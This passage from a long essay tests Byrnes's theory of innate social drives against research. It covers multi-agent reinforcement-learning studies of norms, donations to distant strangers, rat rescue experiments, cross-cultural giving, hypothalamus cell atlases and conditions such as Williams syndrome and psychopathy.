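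Simulations show how each kind of motive can affect a group. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Each agent compared its own recent rewards with everyone else's, and lost points for having less, for having more, or for both. The agents played Clean Up, the game in which somebody has to clean a river so that apples will grow, and Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents could also give up a little reward to fine one another.

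Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Clean Up, a dislike of having more than others helped most. An agent that collected apples while others went without lost points immediately, so it spent more time cleaning the river. In Harvest, a dislike of having less than others helped because it led agents to fine the greediest pickers, who then held back. Both dislikes worked partly by immediately penalising behaviour whose harm came much later, when the apples ran out.

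In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues instead used agents with no dislike of inequality. The agents looked for berries, one kind of which was poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating that they had trouble learning to avoid it. The researchers then made this berry taboo by visibly marking any agent that ate it and letting others punish marked agents. Agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it, because the punishment came much sooner than the illness.

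The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Although the rule had no direct benefit, the group did better with it over the course of training. It gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders, and agents learned to obey only once others reliably punished violations. This suggests that arbitrary rules like Doris's dress code may help a group learn to enforce rules that matter.

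| | Agents that dislike inequality | Agents that learn from sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers built in | A penalty for having less or more than others | Points for punishing a marked agent |
| What the agents learned | When to contribute, hold back or impose fines | Whom to punish, then what to avoid |
| Where the standard came from | The formula | The designers' choice of taboo |

Köster and colleagues gave their agents no built-in sense of fairness but rewarded them for punishing offenders, which is the motive whose origin the reader asked Byrnes about. Their simulation shows how obedience can grow out of enforcement, but not how enforcement begins, so the comparison doesn't show that learning alone is enough. Hughes and colleagues directly gave their agents an exact record of the other agents' rewards, much as the reputation simulations supplied each player's contribution.

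A later design comes closer to Carol. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2023), Eugene Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let agents see every punishment in their group. Each agent learned to predict which behaviour the group would disapprove of, and received an internal reward for punishing in line with that prediction. The agents developed shared norms whose content nobody had specified. These norms benefited the group under some conditions but not others.

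These agents still needed an inborn wish to side with the group. A simulation of Byrnes's full account would have to leave out this wish as well, and give its agents only a food reward, anger at whoever frustrates them and a reward for seeming to please those they regard as friends. Enforcement would not need its own drive if these agents came to punish harmless norm violations between strangers. If they quarrelled only over their own food, as chimpanzees do, the list of drives would still be incomplete.

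## Concern for distant strangers

Suppose Helen, who lives in Leeds, gets a letter from a charity. It says that Amina, a six-year-old girl in Niger, has malaria and that £10 would pay for her treatment. The letter has no photograph. Helen will never meet Amina or anyone who knows her, but she feels a pang and sends the money.

When Helen read about Amina, she saw only ink on paper, which meant nothing to her before she learned to read. Genes can build a circuit that responds to a face, a cry or a touch, but no inborn detector can have responded to Amina. Helen's learned world model supplied everything she knows about the child, which makes concern for distant strangers the best case for the learning view. A chimpanzee can't care about Amina, whatever its drives, because nobody can tell it about her.

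Learning need not have supplied the motive too. Helen may have given because people have praised her generosity before, in which case Amina's recovery has only learned value for her. Or an inborn reward for other people's happiness may have responded to a child Helen only imagined. Either way, the drives could be ones humans share with mice.

### From a letter to a donation

On Byrnes's account, the words activate Helen's concepts of a child, a fever and fear, which form an imagined girl. A predictor that has learned from years of contact with real people responds to this thought and triggers the social attention reflex. For a moment, Helen's brain treats the distress in the scene as Amina's, and the circuit produces a small negative reward. Helen then imagines Amina well again, which produces a small positive reward and makes sending the money attractive.

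With invented numbers, the simplified formula gives:

| What Helen thinks about | Feeling | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own daughter, ill upstairs | −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Amina, ill | −1 | +0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Amina, recovered | +1 | +0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| A statistic about 10,000 ill children | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.1 | −0.025 |

The statistic has the smallest effect because Helen pictures nobody in particular, and the formula has no term for the number of people. If the formula is roughly right, ten thousand sick children can easily trouble her less than one child does.

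Helen gets the reward when she thinks of Amina recovering, whether or not Amina actually does. *Social drives 1* gives the example of someone who realises an hour after a confusing remark that it was a compliment, and feels the pleasure then. A convincing thank-you letter from a fraudulent charity would therefore encourage Helen to give again just as well as a letter from an honest charity.

One difficulty is that a long series of charity letters should gradually train Helen's predictor to stop predicting a child after one, just as uneventful encounters would erase a slight fear of exercise bikes. Other reports may counteract this, as when a friend describes her new baby and Helen holds the baby a week later. If so, concern should fade fastest for the kinds of report that never lead to a meeting. People do become numb to a stream of bad news, but this may just be because they avoid an unpleasant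 thought.

Helen could also keep giving without picturing anyone. Byrnes thinks people reason about morality partly by noticing which thoughts feel good, and that Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward supply much of that feeling. After being moved by a few children like Amina, Helen may come to endorse a general principle about preventing suffering, set up a monthly payment and forget about it.

### Whether a vivid victim attracts more help

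If the reward depends on an imagined person, concern should weaken as that person becomes harder to imagine. The identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one identified person than to many anonymous ones, seemed to confirm this. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that people gave more after reading about Rokia, a girl in Mali, than after reading statistics about hunger. Teaching people about this inconsistency made them give less to identified victims but no more to those described by statistics.

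In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to the treatment of either one sick child or eight. The total needed was the same in both cases, but people reported more distress and compassion for a single identified child than for the group. *Compassion Fade* (2014) suggests that people pay closer attention to one person than to a group, and so form a stronger impression of that person.

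These findings have not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt by Maier and colleagues to repeat the 2007 study and records it as a failure. Identifying the victim explained between 0% and 0.3% of the variation in giving. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 22 earlier experiments, in which the average correlation between identification and helping was a weak 0.05. It fell to 0.002 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

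Kogut and Ritov's result also failed to replicate in a study of 1,835 Americans, who chose how much of an imaginary $5 to give. Neither the number of children nor their names and pictures affected giving, distress or sympathy. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no advantage for appeals about one person over appeals about many. Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that a review led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam found the effect had failed in field experiments too.

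A vivid portrayal of a victim may still change what people feel. In three experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), a child's picture or story produced stronger emotions. But willingness to donate did not increase in any of the four experiments that measured it. In one of them, a letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer made people less willing to give than a description of the hospital's work did.

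These results don't refute Byrnes's circuit hypothesis, which predicts feelings directly and donations only indirectly, but they remove what looked like its best support from charitable giving. In a comment on his essay, Byrnes says that a news story about a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the signals that drive the circuit. Written appeals may all affect the circuit so weakly that a name and a photograph add little. Researchers could test this by comparing a letter with a video call or a meeting, where the difference in vividness is much larger.

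Vividness can't fully explain why people give more to identified victims. In Small and Loewenstein (2003), *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, people could compensate others who had lost money in an experiment. They gave more if the losers had already been chosen than if the choice was still to come. They knew nothing about the losers in either case, so those already chosen were no easier to picture.

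Helen might instead be following an argument about where £10 does most good. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026) combined many studies of charitable giving and found that people tend to give more to charities they think are effective, with a correlation of 0.42. But when experimenters changed how effective a charity seemed, the correlation with giving was only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the argument by itself seems to have little effect on giving.

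Studies of unusually generous people also suggest that feeling matters. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) compared ordinary adults with people who had given an organ to a stranger and with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Both reasoning and empathy were associated with helping. Empathic ability predicted donations to effective causes among the organ donors and effective altruists, and the share of income given to charity among the ordinary adults. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025), effective altruists with a wider circle of moral concern gave more real money to high-impact causes, but those who agreed more strongly with impartiality as a principle did not. These correlations can't show that empathy caused the giving, but they make it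 less likely that generosity toward distant strangers is purely a matter of principle.

### Rats and unfamiliar strains

If learning determines whom an animal cares about, its concern should depend on whom it has lived with. Researchers can control whom a rat lives with, which they can't do with people. In 2014 experiments, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put a rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a tube that opened only from the outside. The pair spent an hour there each day for 12 days. The free rats were all from one white strain, and some of the trapped rats were from a black-and-white strain.

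| Whom the white rat had lived with | Trapped stranger | Rats that learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| White rats | White | 10 of 12 |
| White rats | Black-and-white | 4 of 16 |
| White rats, and one black-and-white rat for two weeks | Black-and-white | 8 of 12 |
| Black-and-white rats from birth | Black-and-white | 5 of 8 |
| Black-and-white rats from birth | White | 1 of 8 |

The last row is the most surprising, because these rats ignored strangers of their own strain. This result counts against an inborn preference for genetic relatives, and against Millidge's suggestion that empathy depends on resemblance to oneself. However, the fostered rats were more anxious than the others, and the study had no comparison group of white pups fostered by white mothers.

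In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Breton and colleagues (2021) then looked for a matching difference in the brain. At 84 places in each brain, they measured a protein that marks recently active cells. The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which also respond to other people's pain in humans, were active regardless of the trapped rat's strain. The nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, was more active than normal only when the trapped rat's strain was familiar, and most active in the rats that had opened the door most often. The rats apparently registered an outsider's distress but were not motivated to end it. A friend-or-enemy setting close to zero would have this effect.

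A newer experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, complicates this explanation. With a divider keeping the two rats apart after the release, four of eight rats freed strangers of the unfamiliar strain, and five of eight freed cagemates. None learned to open an empty tube. In a second group, 31 of 56 rats became helpers, again with no significant difference between cagemates and outsiders. The researchers also suppressed the nucleus accumbens in rats doing the original version of the test. These rats still opened the door, but when the suppression began in the first sessions, they sought friendly contact less afterwards.

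The rats in the 2014 experiments may therefore have learned whose company was safe or pleasant rather than whose distress mattered. The researchers suggest that the divider may have helped by removing the threat of meeting an outsider. The first experiment had eight rats per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias, but the second supports the same conclusion.

Young rats are also less selective about whom they help. *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats* (Breton, Eisner and colleagues, 2022) found that six of eight adolescents freed outsiders, while none of 16 adults did. Only four of 13 adolescents freed their own cagemates. After the release, adolescents played with cagemates but mostly sniffed at outsiders, so they may have freed outsiders more out of curiosity than concern.

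Helen's position is closer to that of a rat behind the divider, because Amina can't hurt her, compete with her or turn up at her house. Distance makes strangers harder to imagine, but it also removes the reasons to fear them.

### Trust and giving in different societies

Societies differ in how people treat strangers, as we would expect if people learn how far to extend their concern. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. The share of recipients who emailed the owner ranged from 14% in China to 76% in Switzerland. In nearly every country, people were more likely to email if the wallet contained money. The range probably exaggerates the differences in honesty, since Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and found that many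 people kept the wallet safe for its owner without sending an email.

Henrich and colleagues asked people in 15 societies to divide money with an anonymous member of their community (*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, 2010). The average gift varied by society, from about a quarter of the money to nearly half. People gave more in societies that bought more of their food instead of hunting or growing it, which suggests that regular trade with strangers teaches people to treat them well.

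Family structure may also affect concern for strangers. In *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019), Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and colleagues found that where kin ties were tighter and cousin marriage more common, people trusted strangers less relative to those they knew, and fewer gave blood voluntarily. They trace much of this variation to the medieval Western Church, which banned marriages between relatives. Similar differences appeared among people who grew up in the same European country but whose immigrant parents came from different places.

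A few centuries are too short for a new brain circuit to evolve, so these differences favour learning as the explanation. But low trust doesn't necessarily mean low concern, because someone who lives where strangers often cheat may be right not to trust them. People in every society studied also gave something, so concern could be inborn everywhere, with experience determining how far it extends. National culture is only part of that experience. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018), which surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, found that altruism varied more within countries than between them.

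The desire for approval could explain some of the cultural differences, if people give what those around them expect. In *Social Norms and Charitable Giving*, Chapman, Spence and colleagues (2026) combined the available studies and found that social norms influenced giving more in collectivist and non-Western settings. However, effects appeared only in published studies that were not preregistered, so selective publication may have produced them.

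### Parental care as the source

In *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013), the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposes that people help strangers using the same brain circuits that mammals use to look after their young. A mother rat fetches pups that have strayed from the nest, even if they aren't hers. Her response depends on the hypothalamus and its connections to the brain's reward system. Preston argues that a similar urge drives people to rescue strangers, especially when the victim is young or helpless, the need is urgent and the helper knows what to do.

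Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups at first, but start to care for them after about a week of constant exposure. Preston sees this as competition between avoidance and approach circuits. The change resembles what happened to the white rats that lived with a black-and-white one, and it suggests how experience could widen concern without creating a new drive.

Preston's account relies on conserved circuits, so it challenges a broad version of the learning view no more than Byrnes's circuit does. Preston would expect Helen to care more about Amina than about an equally distressed man of forty, whereas Byrnes's formula gives the same result for both unless arousal or the friend-or-enemy setting differs. Preston's account explains less about why people enjoy a competent adult's success, and it needs something like Byrnes's predictors to explain how a written report can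 replace the sight or sound of a helpless child. Humans could have both mechanisms.

### Tolerance, and bonobos that help strangers

Evolution may also have changed how people react to strangers. Brian Hare and others have argued that natural selection made humans less fearful and aggressive, much as breeders did with domestic animals. Selection can change such reactions quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed the foxes that reacted least fearfully and aggressively to people. Within several generations, some of the pups wagged their tails and sought human company. If fear normally suppresses concern for outsiders, as the rats behind the divider suggest, reducing fear could release a concern that was already there, which would fit the adjusted-circuit view.

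Bonobos provide some evidence for this idea. In *Bonobos Share with Strangers* (2013), Jingzhi Tan and Hare gave bonobos at a Congolese sanctuary a pile of food and the means to open a door for another bonobo. The bonobos often let another in and shared the food, and they preferred to admit a stranger over a groupmate. In a further experiment, they helped a stranger reach food even though no contact was possible, when they didn't have to give up any of their own. When they had to give up their own food and would get no contact, they didn't share.

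Humans are therefore not the only apes that will help strangers. This also weakens the claim that a larger world model explains the human motive, because chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally intelligent, yet chimpanzees are typically hostile to outsiders and sometimes kill them. A difference in temperament explains this better than a difference in understanding. The temperament could be partly learned, since young bonobos grow up watching relaxed adults. The sanctuary animals were also mostly orphans raised by humans, which may have affected their behavior, but *Cooperation Across Social Borders in Bonobos* (Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck, 2023) reports that wild bonobos groom and share food with members of another group.

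Tan and Hare think tolerance came first, and that language and social norms later extended human generosity to costlier cases. Helen's donation is one such case, because she gives up something of her own for someone she will never meet, which the bonobos would not do. This difference could come from an additional human drive, but Helen also has knowledge that the bonobos lack. She knows what the money will buy, and that Amina will still be ill tomorrow if nobody pays.

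### How motivation moves the boundary

Byrnes explains dehumanization as a failure of the circuit to respond to someone as a person, or as a friend who matters. His example is indifference to the suffering of slaves. A slave owner can know that slaves are human and feel pain, but still react to them as though they were automatons with no desires.

People have a motive to let the circuit fail in this way, as they do when a friend is suffering. Suppose Helen learns that the people who sewed her cheap shirt work in miserable conditions. Thinking about them gives her a reward of −0.1. If she then thinks that they must be used to it, the reward rises to 0. By the learning rule, that thought gains value and will come to mind more easily next time. The same can happen with the thought that they are lazy or just a number in a report, so she can stop caring without ever deciding to.

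We would then expect people to deny feelings most readily to those whose suffering benefits them. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) tested this with animals in *Don't Mind Meat?* People who expected to eat meat soon attributed less of a mind to the animals it came from than people who expected to eat fruit. The experiment shows that motivation can change how much of a mind people attribute to an animal, but the motive could be either sympathy or discomfort at seeming cruel.

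Concern can also extend too far. A teddy bear has a face and is soft to the touch, so it may set off the same crude detectors as a person, and a child can then worry that it is lonely. Byrnes finds it more plausible that anxiety makes people imagine suffering minds than that the prospect of shared pleasure makes them imagine happy ones. In principle the second should happen too, but he struggles to think of examples. Someone with a nagging fear that insects are in pain may be unable to stop thinking about it, and may come to believe it whether or not it is true. Byrnes takes no position on insects, and his theory can't settle who deserves concern, since it only describes what triggers it.

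Other people's approval also affects whom we show concern for, and it often favours helping those nearby. The blogger Jai observed that people blame anyone who gets involved with a problem without fully solving it, even if they don't blame those who ignore it. He jokingly called this the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics. Byrnes explains it by how people learn to recognise a sympathetic friend. Alice seems callous if she chats cheerfully with Bob while he is suffering and then leaves, but if she is abroad and can't help, her inaction reveals nothing about her. Nobody will think worse of Helen for throwing the letter away, but a doctor who goes to Niger, treats half the sick children in a village and flies home may well face criticism.

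The desire for approval can also lead people to pay attention to distant suffering. Byrnes points out that people often feel better after helping someone than they did before they knew about the problem. Relieving their sympathetic distress would only make them feel as they did before, so he attributes the extra pleasure to imagined approval. If Helen's friends admire people who give to malaria charities, she has a reason to keep Amina in mind. She could forget Amina more easily if they mocked such giving.

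## Whether the inborn circuitry differs between species and between people

Behaviour alone hasn't settled whether Helen's donation and a bonobo's help to a stranger come from the same inborn drives. Researchers can also look in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where humans should have cells or pathways that chimpanzees lack if the new-circuit view is right. People also differ from one another, and someone born with unusual drives should have unusual social motives, however well they understand others.

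### A cell atlas of the human hypothalamus

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, but each kind of cell uses only some of them. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it uses. Researchers can count these copies in single cells and group cells with similar counts into clusters. They treat each cluster as a provisional cell type.

Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, did this with 433,369 cells from 11 donors. They compared the neurons with those in a mouse atlas that some of them had built earlier, using the 1,404 shared genes whose activity varied most from cell to cell in both species. A statistical model placed all the neurons in one space, where neurons with similar gene activity lie close together. They averaged the positions of the neurons in each cluster and correlated every human average with every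 mouse average.

Two clusters matched if their correlation stayed above 0.7 after a penalty for falling short of either cluster's best correlation. Suppose a human cluster correlates at 0.90 with mouse cluster A, 0.82 with B and 0.78 with C, and none of the three mouse clusters correlates better with another human cluster. B is 0.08 below A, so its score drops to 0.74 and it still matches. C is 0.12 below A, so its score drops to 0.66 and it doesn't match.

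| Neuron clusters | Total | Without a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 413 | 131 | 32% |
| All mouse | 320 | 70 | 22% |
| Human, from a well-sampled middle group | 91 | 30 | 33% |

Tadross and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch between the human and mouse atlases to differences in the tissue each covered, so the unmatched third of the human hypothalamus can't all be counted as new. Cells from an area that only the human atlas sampled will have no match, even if mice have identical ones. But uneven coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the unmatched share is just as high in the middle group, which comes from areas that both atlases sampled well.

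The number of cells also affects how many clusters appear. The mouse atlas contains 5,244 of the AgRP neurons that drive hunger, and they form five clusters. The human atlas contains 373, which form one cluster that matches all five. Tadross and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the mouse's hunger neurons are more complex, since a small sample can hide subtypes. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 0.7, and a lower one would have produced more matches. On the other hand, they trained their model for longer than usual to mix the two species' data more thoroughly, which might have created some false matches.

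Humans and mice look more alike in the paraventricular nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that produces oxytocin and helps control stress hormones. In *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types*, Resch, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped the cell types of this area in mice and compared them with 3,432 human neurons from two earlier data sets. The human neurons formed 21 clusters, whose gene-expression profiles correlated closely with those of the mouse clusters. The similarity was notable for neurons that release hormones and for a group whose mouse equivalent is involved in stress and parenting.

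Resch and colleagues also found that seven of the clusters in their mouse data contained almost no cells from the mouse atlas that Tadross and colleagues had used. Some human neurons from this area may therefore lack a match only because the older atlas missed their mouse counterparts. But Resch and colleagues didn't count unmatched clusters, so their result can't replace the figure of 32%.

### How much of the difference is specifically human

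We would learn little about what makes humans unusual even from a perfect comparison with mice. The human and mouse lines separated roughly 90 million years ago, whereas the human and chimpanzee lines separated only six or seven million years ago. If all 30 unmatched clusters in the well-sampled group arose on the human side at a steady rate, about 30 × 6/90 = 2 of them would be younger than the split from chimpanzees. The rate was surely not steady, and mice may have lost some cell types that humans kept, but most of the differences are probably much older than our species.

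Littleton, Tadross and Yeo (2025), in *From identity to function*, review an atlas of 465,632 hypothalamic cells from eight male macaques. The gene *NTS* is active in neurons in mice, but in macaques and humans it is active in cells that line the brain's fluid-filled cavities. This difference from mice is therefore not unique to humans, though a comparison of only humans and mice could make it seem so. Macaques and mice also share many types of neuron. *Cross-species analysis defines the conservation of anatomically segregated VMH neuron populations* reports seven types in the macaque ventromedial hypothalamus, an area that mice need for mating and attack, and most of them seem to have mouse counterparts.

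Finding a new cell type also doesn't show that there is a new motive. Several of the unmatched human clusters are in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, which helps regulate eating, body temperature and daily rhythms, so they may have nothing to do with pride or fairness. An atlas of RNA profiles leaves out most of the information needed to understand a circuit, such as which cells connect to which and what happens when they fire.

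Conversely, cells that match can work differently. In humans, one group of neurons that reduces appetite has receptors for both leptin, a hormone from body fat, and GLP-1, the hormone that the weight-loss drug semaglutide imitates. In mice, separate groups of these neurons carry the two receptors. The adjusted-circuit view predicts differences of this kind in social circuits, and counting unmatched clusters wouldn't reveal them.

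The most useful comparison would be with chimpanzees. Researchers have made one for part of the cortex, and a study of the hypothalamus could use the same approach. *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution* sorted cells from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets into the same 24 broad subclasses. The species match partly because the researchers took the subclass labels from an earlier human map. At a finer level, the number of clusters ranged from 103 in marmosets to 151 in humans. In the amygdala, *Transcriptomic diversity of amygdalar subdivisions across humans and nonhuman primates* found the same 13 types of excitatory neuron in all three primate species studied. Byrnes classifies both regions as learning areas, so neither result can show whether humans have a new inborn drive.

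A chimpanzee atlas of the hypothalamus would be easier to interpret if researchers knew which cells to look for. They could start by identifying the genes that mark the isolation and reunion cells Liu and colleagues found in mice, then look for cells with the same markers in chimpanzees and humans. They can't yet do this for Byrnes's friend-or-enemy cells, because nobody has found them in any animal.

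### Copying units and adding cell types

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, propose that learning areas and steering areas grow differently. Learning areas such as the cortex, striatum and cerebellum consist of small units repeated many times. Because the content comes from experience, a general learning algorithm can use the same unit for faces, music or arithmetic, and more copies add capacity. On their account, the human cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years mainly because the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more.

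In the hypothalamus and brainstem, each problem needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires a precise sequence of movements by dozens of muscles, and the circuit must coordinate it with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. An animal can't learn this safely by trial and error. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the special-purpose rules in tax software, which programmers have to write one by one.

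They express the contrast as a power law:

T = k × N^b

Here N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of cell types, and k is a constant. The exponent b is below 1 for learning areas and above 1 for steering areas. For example, with invented exponents of 0.1 for learning areas and 1.2 for steering areas, ten times as many neurons would mean about 1.3 times as many cell types in a learning area and about 16 times as many in a steering area.

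This would explain why the hypothalamus contains so many cell types for its size. But the data behind the two curves come from different regions of the mouse brain, not the same region in different species, so they don't show that any steering area gained cell types as humans evolved. The paper also isn't independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the two subsystems.

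If they are right, a new social drive would probably need new cell types, which evolve slowly. They think six million years may be long enough, since they cite evidence that even the midbrain has gained cell types in recent evolutionary time. But they also describe an easier kind of change, in which puberty, body fat or a rise in social rank alters the strength of existing drives within an animal's lifetime. Evolution could alter the same strengths permanently, as in the adjusted-circuit view, without adding new cell types.

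Chen and Macosko count compassion and social bonding among the drives built into the steering areas. Their best human evidence comes from case studies in which electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain was followed by sudden despair, shame or extreme generosity. These reports suggest that activity deep in the brain can produce feelings that sound distinctively human. But they concern only a few patients, and the current can also affect fibres that pass by the electrode. They also don't show whether the stimulated cells evolved for shame or for some older form of social discomfort that a human then interprets as shame.

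### Oxytocin and vasopressin

Differences between apes are easier to find in oxytocin and vasopressin, the hormones involved in the mouse experiments on reviving and comforting. The hypothalamus releases both into the blood, where oxytocin helps with birth and milk release and vasopressin helps the kidneys retain water. Fibres also carry them to other parts of the brain, where they influence bonding, parenting and aggression. Their effect there depends on where the fibres go and which cells have receptors. The receptors vary much more between species than the cells that make the hormones.

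*Evolution of the Oxytocin and Vasopressin Systems in Humans and Great Apes* (Rogers, 2019) examined brain tissue from humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and rhesus macaques. Chimpanzees had denser vasopressin fibres than bonobos or humans, which Rogers suggests may be related to chimpanzees' greater aggression and territoriality. This fits the observation that bonobos are much friendlier to strangers than chimpanzees are, though no cleverer.

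Humans and other great apes also had more fibres reaching the cortex, including areas involved in empathy, than macaques did. If those fibres help people to respond to others' feelings, part of this circuitry is older than the human line. Rogers did find one difference that might be specific to humans. Chimpanzees had fewer receptors in reward areas for the two hormones than earlier studies had reported in humans. Rogers relates this difference to human pair bonds.

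These are differences in the distribution of old signals, as the adjusted-circuit view predicts. However, the link to behaviour is a correlation across very few species, and chimpanzees and bonobos differ in many other ways. The receptor comparison also relied on published human data, so some of the difference could come from the methods.

An experiment on voles makes the causal claim more plausible. Prairie voles usually form lasting pairs and meadow voles don't. In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species by manipulating the expression of a single gene* (2004), Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to a reward area in male meadow voles. The males then preferred to huddle with a familiar partner. The treatment changed which existing cells responded to vasopressin, without adding a new type of neuron or giving the males a better understanding of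 other voles.

Later work makes it less likely that a single hormone explains social behaviour. Kristen Berendzen and colleagues (2023) bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and the voles still formed pairs and raised young. Brains may have several ways to produce the same social behaviour, so a missing or weaker hormone signal in chimpanzees wouldn't prove that they lack the corresponding motive.

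### What unusual people can show

Inborn differences between people can show that a gene affects motivation without showing that the system involved is new in humans. Appetite is an example. Tadross and colleagues note that up to 0.3% of people carry a harmful mutation in *MC4R*, a gene for a receptor in the brain's appetite system. Some of them become severely obese, although they know as much about food as anyone else. Damage to the same system also makes mice and many other vertebrates obese.

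The same reasoning applies to social motives. If people with an inborn condition are unusually friendly or callous, this is evidence that inborn settings influence those motives, but not that other animals lack the circuit those settings belong to.

### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome lack about 26 genes from one of their two copies of chromosome 7. Most have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, and many are strikingly friendly. Children with the syndrome often approach strangers as though they already knew them.

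The strong interest in people seen in Williams syndrome doesn't seem to come from understanding them better. In *A componential view of theory of mind*, Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan (2000) tested whether children with the syndrome understood that others can hold false beliefs. These children did no better than children with other intellectual disabilities. So a strong interest in people doesn't require an unusually rich model of their minds.

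A lack of social fear may be part of the explanation. Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues (2005) scanned people with Williams syndrome who had intelligence in the normal range. Their amygdalas responded less than other people's to threatening faces but more to threatening scenes without faces. General fearlessness would have reduced both responses. In *Absence of racial, but not gender, stereotyping in Williams syndrome children* (2010), Andreia Santos and colleagues found that children with the syndrome didn't share other children's preference for their own racial group, though they had much the same stereotypes about boys and girls. The study was small, but it supports the idea that wariness normally narrows people's concern for outsiders.

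The genes involved are ancient, and humans and wolves share them. Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues (2017) compared dogs with captive wolves raised by people and linked the dogs' greater friendliness to changes in the same stretch of DNA. The study included only 18 dogs and 10 wolves, so the link needs confirmation. If the link is real, evolution has made another species more sociable by altering these shared genes.

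The change may not act on the hypothalamus or brainstem. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2019) deleted one of these genes, *Gtf2i*, from excitatory neurons in the forebrains of mice, and the mice became more sociable. Most of those neurons are in the cortex and other learning areas. An inborn difference in sociability can therefore come from a change in how learning areas develop, which Byrnes's division makes easy to overlook.

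Friendliness also differs from the motives in dispute. People with Williams syndrome often suffer from anxiety and struggle to keep friends. A strong wish to approach people may contribute to concern for reputation or for strangers, but a person can have that wish without knowing what others will approve of.

### Psychopathy and low arousal

People with psychopathic traits can often predict what others think while caring little about how they feel. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones et al., 2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies to autistic boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but reported less concern for victims. The autistic boys had more trouble working out others' thoughts but reported about as much concern as other boys. Understanding people and caring about them can evidently vary separately, so a better world model isn't enough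 to produce concern.

Both genes and upbringing contribute to these differences. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) estimated from teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins that genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest. In a study of 561 adoptive families, Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) found that adopted toddlers were more callous if their biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, but that frequent praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother protected them from much of this risk.

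Byrnes offers a conjecture about what those genes affect. He thinks two groups of people are diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder: people who have a problem with anger, and people with unusually low arousal, whom most of us would call sociopaths. Because arousal multiplies the rewards from the circuit he proposes, a friend's distress that normally gives a reward of −0.4 would give only −0.04 to a person with a tenth of the usual arousal. The pleasure of a friend's praise would shrink in the same proportion, but a meal would be as rewarding as ever.

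Such a person would understand distress and praise without being much moved by either. Byrnes thinks this also explains why sociopaths so readily appeal for pity, a habit the psychologist Martha Stout regards as a warning sign. Most people are embarrassed to be pitied, but someone who hardly feels approval or disapproval has no reason to avoid it.

There is some evidence for the low arousal. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *53.2 Personality Disorders*, antisocial and unemotional people show little bodily arousal while they wait for an electric shock or a loud noise. Long-term studies found that they had lower levels of stress hormones in childhood, before they committed any crime. Three-year-olds who are slow to learn fear of a warning signal are more likely to commit crimes later. Low arousal therefore comes before the crimes, though it could lead to them in other ways, such as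 by making punishment less frightening.

Other results are harder to explain by a general shortage of arousal. In *The psychopathic individual: a lack of responsiveness to distress cues?* (1997), James Blair and colleagues measured how much prisoners' skin conductance rose when they saw pictures. Psychopathic prisoners reacted less than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress but about as much to threatening pictures, which suggests that their response to distress in particular is weak.

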